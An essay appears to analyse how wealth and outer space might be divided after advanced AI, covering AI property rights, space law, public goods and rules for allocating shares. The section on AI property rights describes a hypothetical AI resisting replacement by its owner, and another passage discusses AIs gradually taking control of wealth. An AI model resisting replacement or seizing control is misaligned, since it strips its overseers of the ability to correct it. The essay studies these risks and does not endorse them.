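$$h_n = (1-a)^n$$

With a leak of 1% per round, humans own half of everything after 69 rounds and 1% after about 460. With a leak of 50%, which according to the essay is closer to what incumbents lose in practice, they own less than 1% after seven rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter, so humans would lose their share sooner.

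But the formula assumes that no wealth ever flows back to humans. If AIs pay humans rent or taxes worth a fraction $b$ of AI wealth in each round, the human share settles at $b/(a+b)$. With $a$ at 1% and $b$ at 0.5%, humans keep a third forever. So the essay goes too far in saying that humans can't mathematically keep a lasting share without capturing all the gains, but it does show that they would need a lasting source of income from AIs. Even without that income, as the essay says, people could get much richer while their share of the total shrank.

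Whether such an income lasts depends on politics. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that once people's share of capital and their usefulness in war have gone to zero, their threats will stop working and they will lose control of the state as well. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* extends the worry to nearly every role that gives people influence, including decision making, art and companionship. Alexander argues in his essay that rich countries needed an educated workforce that was free to move around, and that those workers demanded democracy and then used it to demand a share of the wealth. AI labour would remove that pressure, although he expects existing democracies to last for at least a while without it.

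*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that even if wages vanished, a small fraction of humans would by default still own capital that earns a significant income. That is right for the first years. But retired people can live on investments today because courts and police protect their property, and because they are a large group of voters in a state that still needs its citizens. In the future Kulveit describes, people who live off capital would still legally own their shares, but nobody would have a reason to honour that ownership unless the AIs did.

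### If AIs can own property

Under present law, an AI is its maker's property and owns nothing. Wealth can pass to AIs only informally, as they gain control over things that humans still legally own. Some writers want to let AIs own property because they think it would make humans safer.

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the present situation between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off at peace but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. Once replaced, the AI cannot achieve its goals, so it has a strong reason to resist, and the owner has a reason to strike first. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little, because it already expects the worst. A promise never to switch it off isn't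 credible, because people could break it later.

One proposal for preventing war between humans and AIs is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Humans might then trade computing power for a cure for some cancer. No single contract could prevent a war, because there might be nobody left to sue afterwards. But repeated small trades give each side a reason to keep the peace, since war would end the benefits of future trade. An AI that values victory as much as five years of trade should prefer peace if it expects trade to last longer than five years.

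Humans therefore need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think human labour could stay useful for a long time, even if AIs do every job better. If an AI earns $1,000 an hour doing research and needs an hour of maintenance that a person would do for $20, it should hire the person rather than do the maintenance itself. This works only while the person's work is worth at least as much to AIs as the food, land and energy that keep her alive.

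Guive Assadi avoids that difficulty in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. His version of the proposal doesn't assume that AIs want to hire anyone, since humans could live purely on returns from capital. AIs would leave human property alone because seizing it might damage the capital markets that AIs also use.

Mowshowitz is doubtful because governments and mobs have often robbed groups that were rich and powerless while leaving other people's property alone, and AIs might do the same to humans. An AI investor would have little to fear from a rule that only humans lose their assets. Assadi's argument looks stronger if human and AI owners are hard to separate, for example because they hold shares in the same funds and their contracts depend on each other. AIs could probably untangle these holdings, but having to do so would make taking human assets harder.

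Even if the plan works perfectly, it may secure people's property while shrinking their share of the world's wealth. If AIs start with 1% of that wealth and theirs grows five percentage points a year faster than humans' does, they will own 99% of it after about 184 years. *Consider Granting AIs Freedom* proposes letting AIs own themselves and sign contracts, which would start the same process. This could be an excellent outcome for someone who mainly wants to stay alive and comfortable, but it fails the second condition for someone who wants galaxies.

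### What space law allows now

Nobody has recognised legal title to a star. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had been joined by 109 countries by 2020. Under Article II, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation by claim of sovereignty", by use or occupation, or by any other means.

Lawyers disagree about whether the treaty's ban on national appropriation also stops private owners. One article in The Space Review argues that it does, because Article VI makes each state responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and supervise them, so a company could take no more than its government could. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025), a think-tank report that campaigns to keep space a commons, describes the opposite reading by Rand Simberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, who thinks the treaty bans only appropriation by nations. Simberg's reading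 fits the word "national" fairly well, but a private title is worth something only if a state will defend it. A state that kept everyone else off a planet on behalf of one citizen would come very close to claiming the planet itself, which the treaty bans.

The rules for materials are looser. Since 2015, American law has entitled citizens to own and sell any space resource they obtain, as long as they respect the country's international obligations. The law is in *National and Commercial Space Programs*, the part of the US Code on space, which also includes a 2020 executive order stating that the United States does not view space as a global commons. Common Wealth lists similar laws in Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan. The same countries helped found the Artemis Accords of 2020, which hold that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The Moon Agreement of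 1979 would have created an international body to manage such resources, but only 17 countries had ratified it by early 2025, none of them a leading space power. According to another article in The Space Review, the American law leaves unclear which resources a person can own.

The distinction between land and materials makes sense for a company that mines some ice on the Moon, but much less sense for machines that can take a planet apart. If extraction is legal and has no limit, someone could dismantle Mercury and own all of its material without ever having owned the planet. Article VIII of the treaty also lets people keep ownership of objects they launch or build on a celestial body. Someone who surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could arguably own all the collectors, and their lack of title to the Sun would hardly matter. However, Article IX requires states to respect each other's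 interests and to consult before causing harmful interference, so other countries would have grounds to object.

A country can also leave the treaty by giving a year's notice. Present law is therefore a weak barrier to a determined government or company, but it gives ordinary shareholders, such as people who own index funds, no claim to a star. To own galaxies, they would need new rules that let them buy space with money, which is a fifth condition for the list.

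### Multiplying the conditions

The chance that today's wealth becomes a share of space is the product of five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

$$P = P(1)\times P(2\mid 1)\times P(3\mid 1,2)\times P(4\mid 1,2,3)\times P(5\mid 1,2,3,4)$$

The 81% for the first condition comes from a 2023 survey that Salib and Goldstein cite. Thousands of AI researchers estimated about a 19% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something similarly bad, which leaves 81%. All the other numbers in the table are assumptions, chosen to represent someone who agrees with Alexander that institutions may carry over, someone in the middle, and someone who mostly agrees with Lermen.

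| Condition | Institutions carry over | Middle | Force decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans survive | 90% | 81% | 50% |
| 2. Humans hold the capital | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| 3. An authority enforces old claims | 70% | 50% | 10% |
| 4. It does not redistribute them | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| **Wealth keeps its share** | **25%** | **6%** | **0.2%** |
| 5. Money can buy space | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| **Wealth becomes a share of space** | **18%** | **3%** | **0.04%** |

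Two of the three values in the fourth row are below one half because Alexander, though fairly hopeful about the third condition, finds it "pretty likely" that governments would tax large fortunes away. Voters who accept billionaires for the sake of economic growth may be less willing to accept immortal ones who no longer contribute to it.

A person with $100,000 would get nearly four galaxies if everything went her way and ships could travel at close to the speed of light. Multiplying by these chances gives an expected share of about 0.7, 0.12 or 0.0015 of a galaxy. The first and last differ by a factor of about 440. Disagreement about human survival accounts for a factor of only 1.8, so people who agreed on extinction risk could still expect very different shares. In the middle column, making survival certain would raise the overall chance from 3% to just under 4%, while ruling out redistribution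 would raise it to 10%.

Multiplying the average chance of each condition can make the product too small, because the conditions tend to hold or fail together. Suppose half of the futures in which people survive are orderly, and each of three later conditions has an 80% chance in those futures and a 10% chance in the rest. The average for each condition is 45%, and multiplying three of those averages gives 9%. The true chance that all three hold is about 26%, nearly all of it from the orderly futures. Another mistake is to count one danger twice. The survey's "similarly bad" outcomes may include AIs taking control without killing anyone. If so, the middle column is slightly too pessimistic about the second condition.

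The fourth condition also matters much more to some savers than to others. If a government divided everything equally, someone with $65 million would lose 99.9% of her share, someone with $100,000 would go from one and a half equal shares to one, and someone with $10,000 would end up with more than six times as much as before. In the middle column, futures without redistribution are worth 0.09 of an equal share on average to the person with $100,000. Futures with redistribution add another 0.14 if it always means an equal division, and she would receive that 0.14 even if she had saved nothing.

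## Deciding whether to divide the future into personal shares at all

Before anyone can buy space, someone has to write rules for owning it, and the people who write them have to decide whether to allow private ownership at all. They could give each person a share of the future to control, or they could give nobody a share and let a common procedure, such as a world government, decide how to use the whole.

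How large each share should be is a separate question. For example, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that at the end of AI 2040, differences in wealth from before advanced AI become permanent differences in who owns space. Someone could make this objection to unequal shares and still support equal ones.

### Living next to people you disagree with

People want very different things from the future. Some would fill a galaxy with happy people, some would devote it to God, and others would leave it as it is. If there will be only one plan, each group has a reason to fight for control of it. With personal shares, each group can follow its own plan on its own territory.

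AI Futures Project's scenario AI 2040 ends with everyone receiving a claim on space that they can keep or sell, and its readers argued about this bargain. One did not want to give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out war of ideas, and a bet that whoever won would do better than liberal toleration. People used to fight wars over religion all the time, and each side believed that the other's victory would be terrible, but agreeing to tolerate each other still turned out better than most other deals they tried.

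A rough calculation shows when such a deal is attractive. Suppose a group values territory linearly and cares only about what it controls. If it would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would destroy a fraction $d$ of everything, then fighting is worth

$$p(1-d)$$

of the whole. With an even chance of winning and a war that destroys 20%, fighting is worth 40%, so the group should prefer an even split. But a group with a 90% chance of winning would expect 72% from the same war, and half would look like a bad offer. Toleration is therefore easiest to agree on while nobody knows who would win.

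The groups also have to keep the deal. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of two countries that agree one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by dividing the disputed resources 60 to 40, but the stronger country might then use its new resources to demand more. Private shares therefore still need an authority that can enforce the division.

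Peace between owners may also do little for the people who live under them. When American forces left Afghanistan in 2021, the foreign war ended and Afghan women lost most of their freedom. AI 2040 tries to prevent the worst outcomes of this kind by banning slavery and torture everywhere.

### Spreading mistakes and power

Dividing the future also makes a total failure less likely. Suppose that any plan, however wise, has a 30% chance of turning out worthless. If humanity follows one plan, it has a 30% chance of losing everything. If billions of owners follow independent plans, they will almost certainly waste about 30% of the future, but the rest will go well.

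The average loss is 30% either way, so the choice should not matter to someone who values the whole future linearly, but it matters a lot to someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst case. It would matter to both if owners could see which plans were failing and copy better ones. The plans may not be independent, though. If most owners take advice from the same AI, they will tend to make the same mistake.

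People with their own shares would also depend less on a ruler's goodwill. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state could be unusually stable. Its subjects and leaders would have no outside world to compare it with, and it could let its economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. An authority that only protected property could also turn into a tyranny, but it would have fewer decisions to make, and people would notice sooner if it went beyond them.

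If every government got a share, some dictators would too, and they might end up ruling far more people than are alive today. This is an argument for giving shares to individuals instead.

Personal shares are also easy to explain. Everyone gets a part of space and may use or trade it, but may not use it to enslave or torture anyone. Most people could understand that in a minute and check whether somebody had cheated them. This is an advantage if billions of people have to accept the rule and keep accepting it.

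### What owners might do with their shares

Some owners would do things that almost everyone else considers a waste. One commenter on AI 2040 expected some people to keep their share so that new forms of life there could worship them. Bans on slavery and torture wouldn't prevent every such project. The reader who worried about fanatics pointed out that a region can obey both bans and still lose most of the good it could have contained. If 20 billion galaxies were within reach and a tenth of the owners wasted their shares, two billion galaxies would be lost. A common plan might waste fewer, or all 20 billion.

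AI could also make a creed permanent. Beliefs have changed over the centuries partly because people die and their children disagree with them. Another commenter suggested how this might stop. A believer asks his AI to keep him faithful to his religion, and the AI is good at it. His neighbours do the same to show they are just as loyal, and after a while anyone who leaves himself free to doubt looks suspicious. Assadi gives technical reasons to think such an arrangement could last. AI systems don't have to age or die, they can correct errors when they copy information, and people could reset them if their goals drifted.

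The defender of toleration expected this to affect only a small part of space. He thought few people would both plan strategically for the arrival of superintelligence and be determined never to let their beliefs evolve, and he doubted that dogmatic settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. The critic replied that giving an AI such an instruction takes no strategy, and that among billions of believers somebody is bound to try it.

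The critic is probably right about how it would start. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the most ardent fanatics as people who are sure they have found the one infallible authority, and such people would see no point in leaving themselves a way out. It is much less clear how far the practice would spread. A general rule could require people to understand what they are giving up before they make a permanent commitment. Common government is no safer in this respect, because a world government that adopted a creed could impose it everywhere.

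Even if owners are neither wasteful nor dogmatic, competition between them might lead to a future that almost none of them would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, and his example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly everybody became a farmer or lost their land to farmers. In space, owners who spend all their resources on claiming more territory could similarly crowd out those who spend some on living well.

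A world government could stop this, as could strong cooperation between independent owners. A third possibility is that defence becomes so much easier than attack that owners can safely ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of these, its probability is at least

$$P(\text{no world government})\times P(\text{no cooperation})\times P(\text{no defensive advantage})$$

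where each probability assumes that the earlier safeguards are missing. If each is 50%, which is only an assumption, the result is 12.5%. A supporter of personal shares who wants neither a world government nor binding agreements is therefore relying entirely on defence being easy.

### Projects that everyone values a little

Private owners may also fail to pay for public goods that all of them want, because these goods benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses goods that people want for moral reasons rather than for their own benefit, such as an end to factory farming or new civilisations full of happy people.

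Suppose there are 100 owners with $100 each, and each owner values a dollar spent on a common project at a tenth of a dollar spent on herself. If $x$ is what she spends on herself, $g$ the total that all owners spend on the project and $m$ the value she puts on a dollar of it, her utility is

$$u = x + mg$$

with $m = 0.1$. If she gives a dollar by herself, she loses a dollar and gets ten cents' worth of satisfaction. Nobody gives anything. But if all 100 owners give a dollar, each of them gets $10 worth of satisfaction for it.

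| What the owners do | Money for the project | Value to each owner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | $0 | 100 |
| Everyone pays $10 | $1,000 | 190 |
| Everyone pays $100 | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| All but one pay $100 | $9,900 | 990 for those who pay, 1,090 for the one who doesn't |

The owners face a free-rider problem because everyone is ten times better off if everyone pays, but each owner would do even better if she alone kept her money.

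An agreement to pay makes $N$ owners better off only if $Nm$ is greater than 1, so in this example there must be more than ten of them. If five people owned everything, each would give up a dollar to get 50 cents' worth of satisfaction, so they would all refuse. A dictator who owned everything and had the same preferences would spend it all on himself. This is why Forethought wants power spread widely, provided that people can also coordinate.

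The effect can be very large in a bigger population. Forethought imagines 10 billion people who share $100 trillion. Each person benefits less and less from additional ordinary comforts, but values each additional simulated copy of themselves as much as the last. They value a dollar spent on a common good one five-billionth as much as a dollar spent on those copies. If they don't coordinate, they spend $4 trillion on comforts and $96 trillion on copies of themselves. If they do, they spend $1 trillion on comforts and $99 trillion on the common good, even though their values are the same.

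People might hope to achieve this by contract, without any government. Each owner could promise to pay if all the others do. But if one person out of 10 billion refuses or makes a mistake, the deal collapses. If the contract needs only 90% of people to sign, each person may hope that enough others will sign without her.

Forethought models a contract of this second kind, with everyone equally likely to sign. When 1,000 people each value the project at a hundredth of their private spending, the contract gets enough signatures about a third of the time. For the 100 owners, the chance is about 84%, although the project is worth just as much to each person. Smaller groups succeed more often because each signature is more likely to decide the result. When 100 million people each value the project at a hundred-thousandth of their private spending, the chance of success is about 0.001%, even though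 each would gain $900 for every dollar paid.

Better technology might not solve this. Someone who expects to be offered a contract to help fund a project could alter her own mind so that she no longer cares about it. The organisers would then leave her out and she would pay nothing, but if everyone did the same, nobody would pay. Forethought concludes that taxation by a government is currently the best method, although it has looked less closely at contracts with several rounds.

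Some owners might fund widely shared goods because of an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is large enough, it may contain huge numbers of other people who make decisions much as these owners do. An owner who spends money on a shared good then gets evidence that those people are doing so too, and she may value the combined result far more than her own private spending. This removes the temptation to free-ride, because keeping her money would be evidence that the others are keeping theirs. But the idea only persuades people who think they should act on such evidence even when they cannot affect what the others do, and who think that enough distant strangers reason as they do.

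The case for coordination also depends on how people divide their wealth between themselves and the common good. Today many people seem to give a fixed fraction of their income to good causes, and hardly give more when they learn that their money can do far more good. If that doesn't change, making common goods cheaper won't increase what people spend on them. Spreading wealth can even reduce common spending if private wants are satiable. Suppose the world has 100 units of wealth, each person needs one unit to satisfy their private wants, and they value a unit spent on the common good a two-hundredth as much as a unit spent on those wants. A dictator who owned everything would spend one unit on himself and 99 on the common good, while a hundred equal owners would spend everything on themselves. This difference matters less in a very rich future. With 10,000 units, the dictator would spend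 9,999 on the common good and the equal owners would spend 9,900.

People may also agree to pay for something harmful, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly, which is worse than spending the money on themselves. They might also prefer to cooperate within a smaller group. If a billion nationalists each value a benefit to their nation 100 times as much as one that all 10 billion people want, each of them gains ten times as much by cooperating with the other nationalists as by cooperating with everyone.

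### Asking what humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known proposal for deciding in common. A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had "grown up farther together". It would then act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared, without holding a vote.

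In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. The AI would apply the same reasoning to harder questions, using a detailed model of each person's mind and of how people influence each other. It would consider how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people have it, so a strong, settled preference of 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one of 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should stop and do nothing.

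The argument that it is fair starts with the need for somebody to choose what the first superintelligence will do. Yudkowsky thinks programmers are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He asks what advice he would give al-Qaeda members if they were building the machine and honestly wanted to avoid a mistake. Telling them to adopt his values would be useless, but he could sensibly ask them to look past their present opinions and count everyone in the world, and they would give him the same advice. If all builders follow it, they have less reason to fight over who builds the machine. His later essay *What I Think, If Not Why* repeats that the builders should not put their own values into the AI, though he calls himself strongly individualistic and says some of his most painful memories are of people acting on his behalf.

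He also explains why he would not start by giving each person her own wish. A common procedure can still lead to individual shares later, if people turn out to want them. Starting with individual shares would fix the rules for how owners affect one another, and no single owner could change those rules afterwards, so any mistake in them would be permanent.

This is a good argument if the common procedure works as intended, but if it goes wrong, people may never get anything back. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish 80% might use it to shut out the other 20%, but he still refuses to write a list of rights into the machine, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone. He suggests that one trusted person might look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or switch the machine off. That would protect the excluded 20% much less than a share of their own would.

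People may also fail to recognise the result as theirs. Yudkowsky uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person it came from. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, but he might be unable to understand what he would wish for after centuries of study. Yudkowsky expects some of the future to horrify people alive now, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800.

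*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a modern computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. Even if enough education would turn the hunter into the computer scientist, answering the mathematical question seems a strange way to help the hunter. One possible fix is to ask how the wiser man would help his earlier self. He might remember that he once wanted to be a good hunter and help with that. The hunter could more easily recognise the result as something he wanted, but somebody still has to decide how far the wiser man may overrule the hunter's wishes.

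Nobody can build such a machine yet, and Yudkowsky's essay does not say how to. A reader of AI 2040 asked why its negotiators don't first use their AIs to solve moral philosophy and then divide space. AI Futures Project replied that this is basically the right approach, but that AIs may not be good at philosophy by default. Personal shares have the advantage that people could start using them before anyone solves that problem.

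### Personal shares with a tax

A mixed system would let people own shares and tax them to pay for common projects. In the example with 100 owners, a 10% tax raises the value to each owner from 100 to 190, and each still controls 90% of their money. Forethought suggests that taxation may also be the best way to fund scientific research and defence against aliens on a galactic scale.

The tax works less well if people disagree about the project. If 60 of the 100 owners value it and the other 40 don't care, the same tax leaves the 60 with 190 and the 40 with 90. A majority could also vote for a project that isn't worth the money. Suppose 51 owners value each dollar spent on a project at 1.5 cents and the rest don't value it at all. If everyone pays a dollar, each supporter gets $1.50 of value and votes yes, but the project is worth only $76.50 in total and costs $100. Letting voters choose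 where part of their own tax goes could reduce this problem, though it would bring back some of the free-riding.

A tax largely solves the problem of funding common projects, and a government strong enough to collect it could also restrain ruinous competition. The tax does little about waste or permanent creeds, because owners still control most of their shares, so those problems need separate limits on what owners may do. It also brings back some dependence on rulers, since a government that can take 10% may be able to take everything. A fixed cap on the tax would help only if something stronger than a promise enforced it.

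Timing may matter as much as the mixture. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions about space governance and making new global arrangements explicitly temporary among its priorities. Shares that expired after a thousand years, for instance, would let people correct the rules later, and each year of waiting loses only about three galaxies. But if everyone waits until it is clear who would win a fight, the likely winners will have less reason to share. It would make sense to agree early that everybody will get something and that common projects will have a claim on part of the resources, and to leave the permanent division of distant galaxies until people better understand what they are dividing.

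## Choosing who gets a share and how large

People who agree that individuals should own parts of the future still have to decide how much each person gets. Most proposals divide the shares by one of five rules: equally, according to existing wealth, in favour of the worst off, as a reward for contributing, or according to what each side could win in a fight.

The table compares what two people would get, measured in equal shares of about $65,000 of today's wealth, or at most two and a half galaxies, each. The last two rows depend on assumptions explained below.

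| Rule | Someone with $10,000 | Someone with $100,000 | Who gets the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 | 1 | Nobody |
| Existing wealth | 0.15 | 1.5 | The richest (15,000 for each $1 billion) |
| Priority to the worst off | About 1 | About 1 | People with the greatest needs |
| 10% to contributors, the rest equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | A million contributors, with about 800 each |
| Bargaining by power | 0, 3 or 12, depending on her passport | The same | Citizens of the strongest countries, if their governments share |

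No survey seems to have asked the public to choose between these rules, so it is hard to say which most people would accept.

### Equal shares

The simplest argument for equal shares is that nobody made the galaxies, so nobody starts with a better claim to them than anyone else. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls offers another way to reach equal shares. He asks which rules people would choose for their society if they did not know who they would be in it, an imaginary situation he calls the original position. Someone who might turn out to be either the founder of an AI company or a farmer without a bank account has no reason to favour founders.

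How strongly this supports equality depends on what she wants. Suppose the alternative to equal shares is a world where one person in a thousand gets a thousand shares and everyone else stays at today's 1,500 watts. The economist John Harsanyi thought people in this position should assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose whatever gives them the most on average. If her preferences are linear, both worlds are worth about one share to her, so she has no reason to prefer either. If they are logarithmic, the equal world gives her 33.5 tenfold increases over 1,500 watts, while the unequal one gives her an average of 0.04.

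Rawls rejected Harsanyi's method. He thought that people who know nothing about their own position have no basis for assuming an equal chance of being anyone, and that they would protect themselves against the worst outcome because they cannot repeat the gamble. The two methods lead to similar allocations for people whose wants are mostly satiable, but to different ones for people with linear preferences, who are also the most interested in owning galaxies.

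Equal shares need not be identical, since some people will want a nearby star more than a distant galaxy. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a test for dividing unlike things fairly in 1981. He imagined shipwrecked people who each get the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for what is on their island. The division is fair if nobody would then rather have someone else's purchases than their own.

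It also matters whether the rule treats countries or people as equal. Foresight Institute points to the international conference that divided up radio bands by country, which gave small nations large amounts of bandwidth to sell. If the 193 members of the United Nations split space this way, each would get about 41 million equal shares. That would be 4,100 shares per citizen in a country of 10,000 people, but about one thirty-fourth of a share per citizen in India.

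The main weakness of a per-head rule is that it rewards groups for increasing their numbers. A religion or a political movement would have a reason to win converts and have children before the division. This matters a great deal once minds can copy themselves, but it probably doesn't matter much among ordinary humans, because many people expect superintelligence to arrive in less time than it takes to raise a child.

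### What existing wealth can justify

The philosopher Robert Nozick defended unequal holdings in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up rich without wronging anyone. On Nozick's view, people are entitled to whatever they got by voluntary exchange from someone who was entitled to it. A shareholder who bought stock in an AI company with her wages can claim her dividends on the same grounds, along with anything she later buys with them.

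Nobody can buy a galaxy until somebody owns one, so the argument needs a theory of first acquisition. In the classic theory, from John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), a person comes to own land by working it, as long as there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke compares this to drinking from a river, which takes nothing from a neighbour who still has the whole river.

Nozick accepted a version of this but saw that it gives odd results beyond farmland. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars owns the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He also asked why people who mix their labour with something should gain the thing instead of just losing the labour, since pouring a can of tomato juice into the sea doesn't make someone the owner of the sea. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes each carry a 30-gram device, and it would be strange if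 sending one to a galaxy made the sender the galaxy's owner. A first-come rule would also reward the kind of grab that Forethought warns about.

Locke's condition could allow either very small claims or almost unlimited ones, depending on how it is read. If "enough, and as good" means that everyone else must be able to take as much, then with 20 billion galaxies and 8 billion people nobody may take more than two and a half, so the rule about first acquisition becomes a rule of equal shares. Nozick preferred a weaker reading, under which others must not end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned and free to use. Nobody uses distant galaxies today, so one owner could take billions of them and still meet this condition.

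The weaker reading seems too easy to satisfy, because losing the chance to settle a galaxy is a real loss even if people could not have gone this year.

Luck egalitarians object to the starting point because they think it is unfair for some people to have less than others through no choice or fault of their own. Dworkin distinguishes option luck, the outcome of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, such as being born blind. An investor who put her savings into AI stocks took a gamble, so some of her gain is option luck. But she could take that gamble only because she had savings, lived in a country with a stock market and, unlike a child born in 2025, was an adult in the right decade.

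Chamberlain's fans could also decide not to buy a ticket next season. If wealth at one moment sets the division of space forever, people can't change the division later. People who expect such a rule will also try to hold as much wealth as possible when it takes effect. For an AI company, that means gaining control over more AIs and spending less on making them safe.

### Priority to the worst off

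Rawls's difference principle allows some people to have more than others if this makes the worst-off group better off than it would otherwise be. Higher pay for surgeons can pass this test if it gets poor patients better surgery.

In a very rich future, the principle would give people nearly equal shares. Suppose a government had a thousand times the world's current wealth to distribute, and used it to bring everyone to the same total. Each person would end up with about $65 million, except those who already had more. Ending today's poverty would take almost none of the new wealth, and someone with $10,000 would receive only about 0.1% more than someone with $100,000.

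Differences in need could matter more than differences in wealth. If someone has an incurable illness, a rule that always serves the worst off first could use many galaxies' worth of resources on tiny improvements for her. A milder rule that gives extra weight to the worst off, but also considers how much they would gain, would stop giving her resources long before that.

Rawls meant his principle to apply within a single society and rejected applying it globally. He argued that peoples govern themselves and should bear the results of their own choices about saving and population. That is a poor reason to divide space unequally, because no country's choices created the galaxies.

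### Rewards for people who helped

The difference principle can still justify large rewards if they help everyone survive. Space is there whatever anyone does, but whether people live to use it depends on what they do now. Let $p$ be the chance of survival without rewards, $r$ the fraction of resources set aside for them and $\Delta$ the amount by which they raise that chance. Someone with linear preferences who expects no reward herself should agree to them if

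$$(p+\Delta)(1-r) > p$$

The survey of AI researchers implies an 81% chance of survival. If a reward fund took 10% of each share, someone with linear preferences would gain only if the fund raised that chance above 90%. Someone with logarithmic preferences should agree to the fund if it raises the chance to 81.1%, because losing a tenth of a galaxy-sized share hardly affects her. Someone with satiable preferences should agree to it for almost any improvement.

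AI 2040's epilogue mentions a fund that gives 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. Critics object that people who fear permanent inequality will accumulate wealth rather than behave altruistically in the hope of a prize, and that any measure of altruism would be unusually easy to game.

The first objection is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the fund pays out in proportion to what people donated, and the other 90% of resources follows wealth. If $D$ is the total of all donations that count and $W$ is the world's wealth, a selfish person gets more by giving away a dollar than by keeping it whenever

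$$\frac{0.1}{D} > \frac{0.9}{W}$$

This holds as long as counted donations stay below a ninth of the world's wealth, or about $58 trillion. Even if people think the fund is only a fiftieth as likely to pay out as their property is to survive, the limit is still over a trillion dollars. A credible fund would therefore attract plenty of greedy people. But it is hard to make anyone believe in the prize when nobody has promised it yet and no institution is responsible for it.

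People gaming the rules is a bigger problem. If a million people qualify, each gets 800 equal shares, but if a billion learn how to qualify, each gets only 0.8 and the fund pays for a huge amount of paperwork. Some would donate to a foundation run by a relative. A panel that looked back at what people achieved would be harder to fool than a formula, especially if a superintelligence helped it, but the people who appointed the panel could favour their friends.

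Builders of AI have the most obvious claim to a reward, since without transformative AI there might be little to divide, but their reward would be small if it were based on the number of galaxies saved. A year of delay loses only about three galaxies, little more than one person's equal share, so everybody who helped to bring AI forward by a year would have to divide one or two shares between them. By comparison, someone who cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 20 galaxies on average.

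The builders can answer that people matter more than galaxies. About 60 million people die each year, and many of those who die in the last year before a cure for ageing would have lived if AI had come sooner. This is a good argument for speed if speed doesn't add to the risk. But with 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point would kill 80 million people on average, more than would be saved by AI arriving a year sooner. Each builder's contribution is also small if a rival would have done the same thing six months later. Today's AI systems also learned from text that hundreds of millions of people wrote, most of whom got nothing for it.

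Large prizes can make survival less likely. Suppose that if a researcher leads the work herself, there is a 90% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that she saves the world. If she steps aside, the chance that everyone dies falls to 85%, and otherwise someone else saves the world. Everyone should want her to step aside. But suppose the person who saves the world gets 800 shares and everyone else gets one. If she values shares linearly and cares only about herself, leading is worth 80 shares to her and stepping aside is worth 0.15.

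The prize fails because nobody can penalize people who gamble and lose, since everyone is then dead. To make her step aside in this example, the prize would have to be below 1.5 shares. A cap that low would reward a person who saved the world about the same as anyone else who was very helpful. It would discourage overconfident people from starting risky projects, but it would give people little selfish reason to make a huge sacrifice.

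Another possibility is to start everyone with one share and take part of it away if they recklessly endanger others. No share would fall below zero, so that no one has a reason to build a hell for their enemies. This rule would still miss some reckless people. If someone switches on an untested AI and it turns out to be safe, she may look as if she took no risk. A fair judgment would have to depend on whether the evidence she had at the time justified switching it on.

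Past generosity also doesn't guarantee good conduct later. Someone who funded excellent safety research in 2026 could do something awful with 800 shares of space in the year 3000. Adding a small, capped bonus to equal shares would keep some of the incentive while giving a few recipients much less control over the future.

### Bargaining by power

Under this rule, each side gets what it would expect from a fight plus part of what the sides save by avoiding one. A side with a 90% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of everything would expect 72% from fighting. If the two sides split the saved 20% evenly, the stronger gets 82% and the weaker 18%. Both do better than they would by fighting, so neither has a reason to break the agreement while their strengths stay the same, which no other rule on the list guarantees.

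Dividing resources by bargaining power gives nothing to anyone who can't fight. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) considers hypothetical bargaining as a way to weigh different beings' preferences, but warns that it comes very close to "might makes right". The paper adds that this approach gives no guidance to negotiators who want to help vulnerable people regardless of those people's bargaining power.

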